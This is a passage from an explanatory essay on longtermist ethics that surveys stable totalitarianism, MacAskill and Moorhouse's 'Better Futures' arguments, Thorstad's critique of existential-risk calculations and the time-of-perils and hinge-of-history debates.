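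The first step assumes a reliable way to give an AI system a goal and keep it fixed, which nobody has yet. Copies protect against accidents, but a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Distance may also weaken control, since orders take years to travel between stars. Rulers could, however, send an enforcer with every settlement. The same methods could also protect a good constitution or a treaty that prevents war.

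According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1 per cent, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. A totalitarian government would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and no government has come close to completing the second step. Both figures are at best informed guesses, but they show that people who take the danger seriously can still think it unlikely.

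### How narrow the target is

The future could also fall short without a tyrant. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they choose, with no war and hardly any suffering, even among animals. They argue that this future might still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible.

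To make such fractions meaningful, they count extinction as 0 and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as 1. A future scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Futures above 0.5 are "mostly great", and those above 0.9 are near-best.

Their simplest model calculates a future's value by multiplying its scores on the things that matter, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If there are five such things, each with a random score between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5, but the average product is only 1/32, or about 0.03, because one low score makes the whole product low. A future at the 99.99th percentile has a value of about 0.64, and only about one future in 160 reaches half of that.

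The result depends heavily on the five scores being independent, but a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably do better on the others. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, which is still a minority but a much larger share than if the scores were independent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a more general argument about how value grows with resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if twice the resources can always produce twice the value, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Settling the other galaxies would not be enough either, because the best uses of a galaxy are probably far better than ordinary ones.

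Others think that value has a ceiling, so that one happy solar system might already get more than halfway to it. Whether this makes a great future easy to reach depends largely on how one counts bad things. Suppose good and bad have separate ceilings of equal height. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could come close to the ceiling for good. But if just one of those stars were as bad as the happy solar system is good, the civilisation would also be more than halfway to the ceiling for bad, and its total value would fall below half the maximum. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying a single ceiling avoids this. But it also implies that if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happy ones, adding one happy solar system would produce a mostly great future, which the two philosophers find hard to believe.

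### What convergence would require

People might still hit a narrow target by aiming at it, just as they build aeroplanes even though hardly any arrangement of metal can fly. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have to happen for most people to aim at the best future. Those with power would have to reach an accurate view of what is good, and want to act on it, before anything put the best futures out of reach. Some readers of their drafts thought this so likely that they believed even a world dictator would probably end up doing the right thing.

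It is doubtful that people would come to agree on what is valuable, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the moral truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't care, or so demanding that they prefer not to learn it. If it is false, nothing beyond people's own starting views would lead them to agree. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. Present agreement on things like health and wealth is weak evidence, because these are useful for almost any purpose. People whose values differ slightly may want similar things now but very different things once they can pursue those values much further.

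They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This might work even if only one person in a million held the correct view and cared enough to bargain for it. It would fail if a few rulers held all the power and none of them shared that view, or if the majority banned what the minority valued most. Threats could be worse still, since someone could extort resources from people who care about suffering by creating it or threatening to.

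MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Objections to measuring the future this way

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by lost value ties the subject to one group's values. They would study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The objection also applies to the *Better Futures* essays, because how much a future falls short depends on whose standard one uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer it by comparing many moral views and finding that, under most of them, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible. But they consider only views that can rank every possible future and weigh gambles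 between them, and many people's values don't allow this.

Another difficulty is that the best future would be hard to influence. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his approach. But people may not need to know what the best future is in order to avoid threats and tyranny or to keep their institutions open to correction.

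The scale can also mislead. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value sounds barren but could be far better than the world today. A low score means that things could have been much better, and it doesn't make the hundred billion people in a common-sense utopia any less happy.

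## What follows for reducing existential risk

If physical law guaranteed survivors, nobody would need to spend anything on preventing extinction. No such guarantee seems to exist, so people's efforts could decide whether humanity survives. But the possibility of extinction doesn't by itself justify spending heavily to prevent it. The laws of physics also permit a meteorite to hit any given house, and few people reinforce their roofs against one. Whether heavy spending is justified depends on how large the risk is, how far people can reduce it and how much they stand to lose.

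### The argument from enormous stakes

In 2003 Bostrom compared settling space sooner with making settlement more likely to happen at all. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1 per cent of the available time. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than settling space 10 million years sooner.

He put numbers on the argument in 2013. Suppose humanity never leaves the Earth, and a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives:

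10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The argument has four premises:

- existential risk is substantial;
- people can reduce it;
- the future will be large and good if no catastrophe happens;
- future people count, including those who will exist only if humanity survives.

Some philosophers reject the last premise because they think creating a happy person is morally neutral. Others distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number. The asteroid surveys of the 1980s and 1990s are at least one encouraging sign that people can reduce the risk. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that the surveys cost about 14 cents per expected life saved, counting future lives.

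Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that expected value is the right guide. He objects that the future probably holds far fewer people than Bostrom's figures suggest, especially if existential risk is high.

### Why a high risk makes the future small

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised. Every century that humanity completes has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of completing i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

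v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...] = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of completing this century rises by fr. Completing it brings v for the century itself, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

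fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when r is higher, the same proportional cut adds more to the chance of survival but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

Reducing existential risk by a given number of percentage points saves fewer expected lives when the risk is high. In Bostrom's example, with a billion lives and a 20 per cent risk per century, the expected number of lives still to come is 4 billion rather than 10¹⁶. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

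A gain of fv can still be large, since v is the value of everything that happens to everybody for 100 years. One per cent of that would justify a great deal of spending. But it isn't the astronomical value Bostrom claimed, and other good causes could compete with it.

Thorstad also considers cases in which later centuries are worth more than this one. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains half a century's value. If it grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5 centuries. With a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same cut would gain 50 centuries under linear growth and almost 50,000 under quadratic growth. Optimists about risk therefore still have far more reason than pessimists to reduce it.

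Endless exponential growth would be an exception to this pattern. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite when each century is worth at least 25 per cent more than the last. Thorstad finds such growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Growth of 25 per cent per century is only about 0.2 per cent a year, but even that could hardly continue forever.

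### A time of perils

A constant risk is the assumption that matters most. Suppose instead that Sagan was right about a time of perils. The risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level q for good. The safe period is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to anyone who reaches it, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first term is never more than fv. The second is the added chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries like the present one. Under a constant risk, the gain would be 0.1.

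| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 16.)

The gain from reducing existential risk is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything they can to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

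Pessimism about the present can again strengthen the case for reducing existential risk if the danger is brief. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to a fixed low level, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much when the risk in each dangerous century is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in this way. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how greater wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. International unity, for example, would help because a country with 5 per cent of the world's people has little reason to count the harm to everyone else. But Thorstad estimates that uniting such countries would make them give the problem at most 20 times as much weight.

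In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, growing wealth can drive existential risk towards zero. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should move workers and research into safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but points out that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which pessimists think they are nowhere near doing.

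In the near term, settling other planets would help mainly against natural hazards. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing every other risk, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

These doubts are reasonable, but a low risk is not far-fetched. The fossil record suggests that our ancestors faced a risk of roughly 0.01 per cent per century, the lowest level in the table. It is harder to explain how people could return to that level while keeping their present technology. Even if they did, any constant risk would eventually end humanity, because indefinite survival requires the risks over all future centuries to add up to a finite sum.

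### Three charges against the large numbers

Thorstad accuses Bostrom and others of confusing cumulative risk with the risk in a single period. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a cut in the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Common estimates for this century are about 100,000 times higher. Nobody alive controls the risk in distant centuries. If this generation runs a one in ten risk, the next 100,000 centuries would have to be entirely safe to bring the average down to one in a million per century.

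The charge is fair against anyone who calls such a change small while assuming a constant risk. It is much weaker if the danger will soon end, because most of the cumulative risk then falls in the next few centuries, which people alive now can affect.

Thorstad also argues that estimates ignore background risk, meaning all the other ways humanity might end. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a catastrophic engineered disease by 1 per cent. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the disease risk is 2 per cent per century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to $250.

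The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these figures they would do better. But $250 is still far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments are willing to pay. If the disease risk is lower, at 1.4 in 10,000 per century, the cost rises from $18 to about $36,000.

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns population. MacAskill's figure of 50 million billion future people assumes that the Earth stays nearly full for 500 million years. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink, because fertility is below two children per woman in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

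This projection assumes that reproductive habits will stay the same for centuries, but they have changed greatly in the past two. Groups with large families might become the majority, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that labour-saving inventions haven't reversed the decline so far. He also notes that digital minds might multiply much faster than people.

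Even if people expand rapidly into space, the result is still sensitive to such details. Christian Tarsney modelled people settling the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. On his figures, spending on survival is better than spending on present-day health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If each new settlement grows for 1,000 years before it sends anyone onward, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold drops to about 0.15 per cent.

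### How much a small probability can carry

Most of Thorstad's critics accept his algebra but object to applying one model with complete confidence. In *x risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that people should also give some weight to futures in which the risk varies, including those where a time of perils is followed by lower risk.

Even a small chance that existential risk will fall can greatly increase the value of reducing it now. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will stay there for two centuries and then fall to one in a million per century. If the risk does fall, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 16,000 centuries' worth of value. The expected gain is therefore about 160 centuries' worth, compared with 0.1 if they were certain that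 the risk would stay constant.

Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, discusses the 0.1 per cent annual extinction risk used in the Stern Review on climate change. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the 0.1 per cent figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally plausible should give humanity about an 18 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4 per cent.

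The same reply separates dangers that are present every year, such as asteroid impacts, from those that people might face only once. If superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, or if people get through its invention safely, that danger may not return. Treating it as a permanent yearly risk would exaggerate it.

Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that his critics assign these probabilities without arguing for them. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for aeons, and nobody thinks it deserves a 1 per cent chance. The time of perils hypothesis, as its supporters use it, combines four claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the probability that all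 four are true near 1 per cent, or even near one in 100,000.

He adds that his critics cannot keep answering objections by saying that they need only a small chance of being right, because each such answer lowers the expected value by a few more powers of ten. Some philosophers also think people should disregard probabilities below a certain threshold, and multiplying many small chances together could give a probability below it.

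Chappell replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. This seems right, and it applies to both sides. In the example above, the possibility of a time of perils would matter less than the constant-risk case only if its probability were below about one in 160,000. Such confidence about the next few centuries would be hard to justify, given that low risk was normal until recently. But there is also no good argument for the 1 per cent figure, so the value of reducing risk could be anything from modest to enormous.

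### Whether this century is special

Even someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis might do more good by saving money for later. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) examines Derek Parfit's claim that the next few centuries are the most important in human history. He defines a period's influence as the expected good people can do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. At a 5 per cent return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so altruists should spend now only if present opportunities are unusually good.

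MacAskill doubts that people alive today are among the most influential in history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come and we think of ourselves as random draws from among them, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome such a low starting probability. He compares the claim to seeing a supposedly shuffled pack dealt in perfect order, which would lead a sensible observer to suspect that nobody had shuffled it. Similarly, people who seem to find themselves at the hinge of history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

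He also argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing of most existential risks, would have done better to pass money on to us. If knowledge keeps improving, perhaps we should also pass money on to later generations.

MacAskill takes two counterarguments seriously. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a few people can affect everyone. Economic growth is also too fast to last, since if it continued at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, we would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that influence could plausibly peak in the next few millennia, but probably not in our lifetimes.

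In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that this definition assumes the answer to the question that worried Parfit. MacAskill asks whether we are influential members of a civilisation that will one day reach the stars, but Parfit thought the present mattered because humanity might not get that far. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the starting probability should be the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which depends mostly on the short ones, rather than 1 divided by the average of N, which depends mostly on the long ones. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last, each has at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people still to come. That is about 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

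Mogensen finds the argument from the past unclear because it depends on how we distinguish spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. The distinction is hard to draw for longtermists because almost everything they consider worth doing brings its benefits later.

Money saved until the 23rd century can't prevent an existential catastrophe in the 21st, which limits the case for waiting to spend it. Saving makes sense for problems that will still exist later and for dangers that people don't yet know how to reduce, but not for a danger that people could reduce now and that may strike before the savings mature.

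### How large the danger is

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes at about one in 10,000. By those estimates, human-caused risk is more than 1,600 times natural risk. He attributed almost two thirds of the total to misaligned AI and put the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. His estimate of natural risk is consistent with the limits that humanity's long survival places on it, but those limits are not evidence for his estimate of the total.

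Other estimates vary widely. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 19 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave 6 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 1 per cent. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out.

Views published in 2025 differ at least as much as earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whereas the RAND researchers thought extinction was implausible by the routes they studied unless someone intended it. These are conditional judgements about particular dangers, so they can't be averaged into a new estimate of total risk. The disagreement is mostly about what advanced AI will do, which no record of past disasters can settle.

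### How much risk is acceptable

Tegmark and Bostrom described a one-in-a-trillion annual risk of a collider destroying the Earth as reassuringly small. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objects that even this risk may be too high to accept, because the disaster would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. He argues that accepting it would be highly inconsistent with radiation policy, and that people should be more cautious about destroying the Earth than about a hazard to a few individuals.

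With about 8 billion people alive, a risk of 10⁻¹² per year means 0.008 expected deaths a year, or one every 125 years, which alone would not worry most regulators. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are also counted, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, which no safety agency would accept for a physics experiment. If Thorstad's constant-risk model is right, the future adds only a few billion lives, and the expected loss stays near 0.01 lives a year. Kent's standard therefore depends largely on the number of future lives, unless one gives extinction extra weight for other reasons.

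The disputed limit would also be hard to apply to everything. Ord estimates natural risk at about one in a million per year, a million times higher than the limit. A project that added 10⁻¹² to the risk but helped people reduce natural risk by even a thousandth would make humanity safer overall. Kent's argument is most persuasive for experiments without such a benefit, and for decisions that a few people make on everyone's behalf.

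### Survival or a better future

The argument from enormous stakes supports improving the future as well as ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and surviving futures achieve on average 10 per cent of the best feasible value. That 10 per cent is the top of the range MacAskill gives in connection with the *Better Futures* essays. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 16 per cent.

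This shows where there is more to gain, but effort may achieve more elsewhere. People can count warheads and monitor laboratories, but nobody knows how to double the value of the next million years. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a better law or a kinder culture may not last. If the risk of extinction stays high, it cuts short the benefits of both improvements and survival.

The value of preventing extinction depends on how good the future would be. If surviving futures contained more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would do more harm than good. People who are unsure whether the future would be good can favour work that both reduces the risk of extinction and improves the future if humanity survives, such as preventing wars between great powers or stopping any small group from taking control of the world.

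### Reasons closer to home

People who don't care about the distant future still have a reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive. With 8 billion people in the world, cutting the chance of extinction in the next few decades by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. A high risk strengthens this argument, unlike in Thorstad's model, because the number of people already alive doesn't shrink as the risk rises.

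Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered disease at one in 30. If that is treated as a risk of extinction, and the imagined $250 billion programme cut it by 1 per cent, the programme would save about 2.7 million living people in expectation, at roughly $94,000 each. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the programme would be good value by their standards even if it were 100 times less effective. Bed nets, at about $5,000 per life, would save more people for the same money.

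*High risk, low reward* accepts that some measures may be cost-effective enough to be justified in this way. Thorstad also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

These reasons apply almost equally to catastrophes that leave survivors. Parfit imagined one war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and another that kills everyone. If only the people now alive count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse because of the people who would never live.

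Other reasons to care about that last 1 per cent don't depend on adding up future lives. Some philosophers point out that extinction would leave shared projects unfinished and end every family, culture and tradition. A scientist working on a cure, or a parent handing down a language, depends on other people to continue the work. For them, the loss would be great even if only a few more generations would otherwise have lived.
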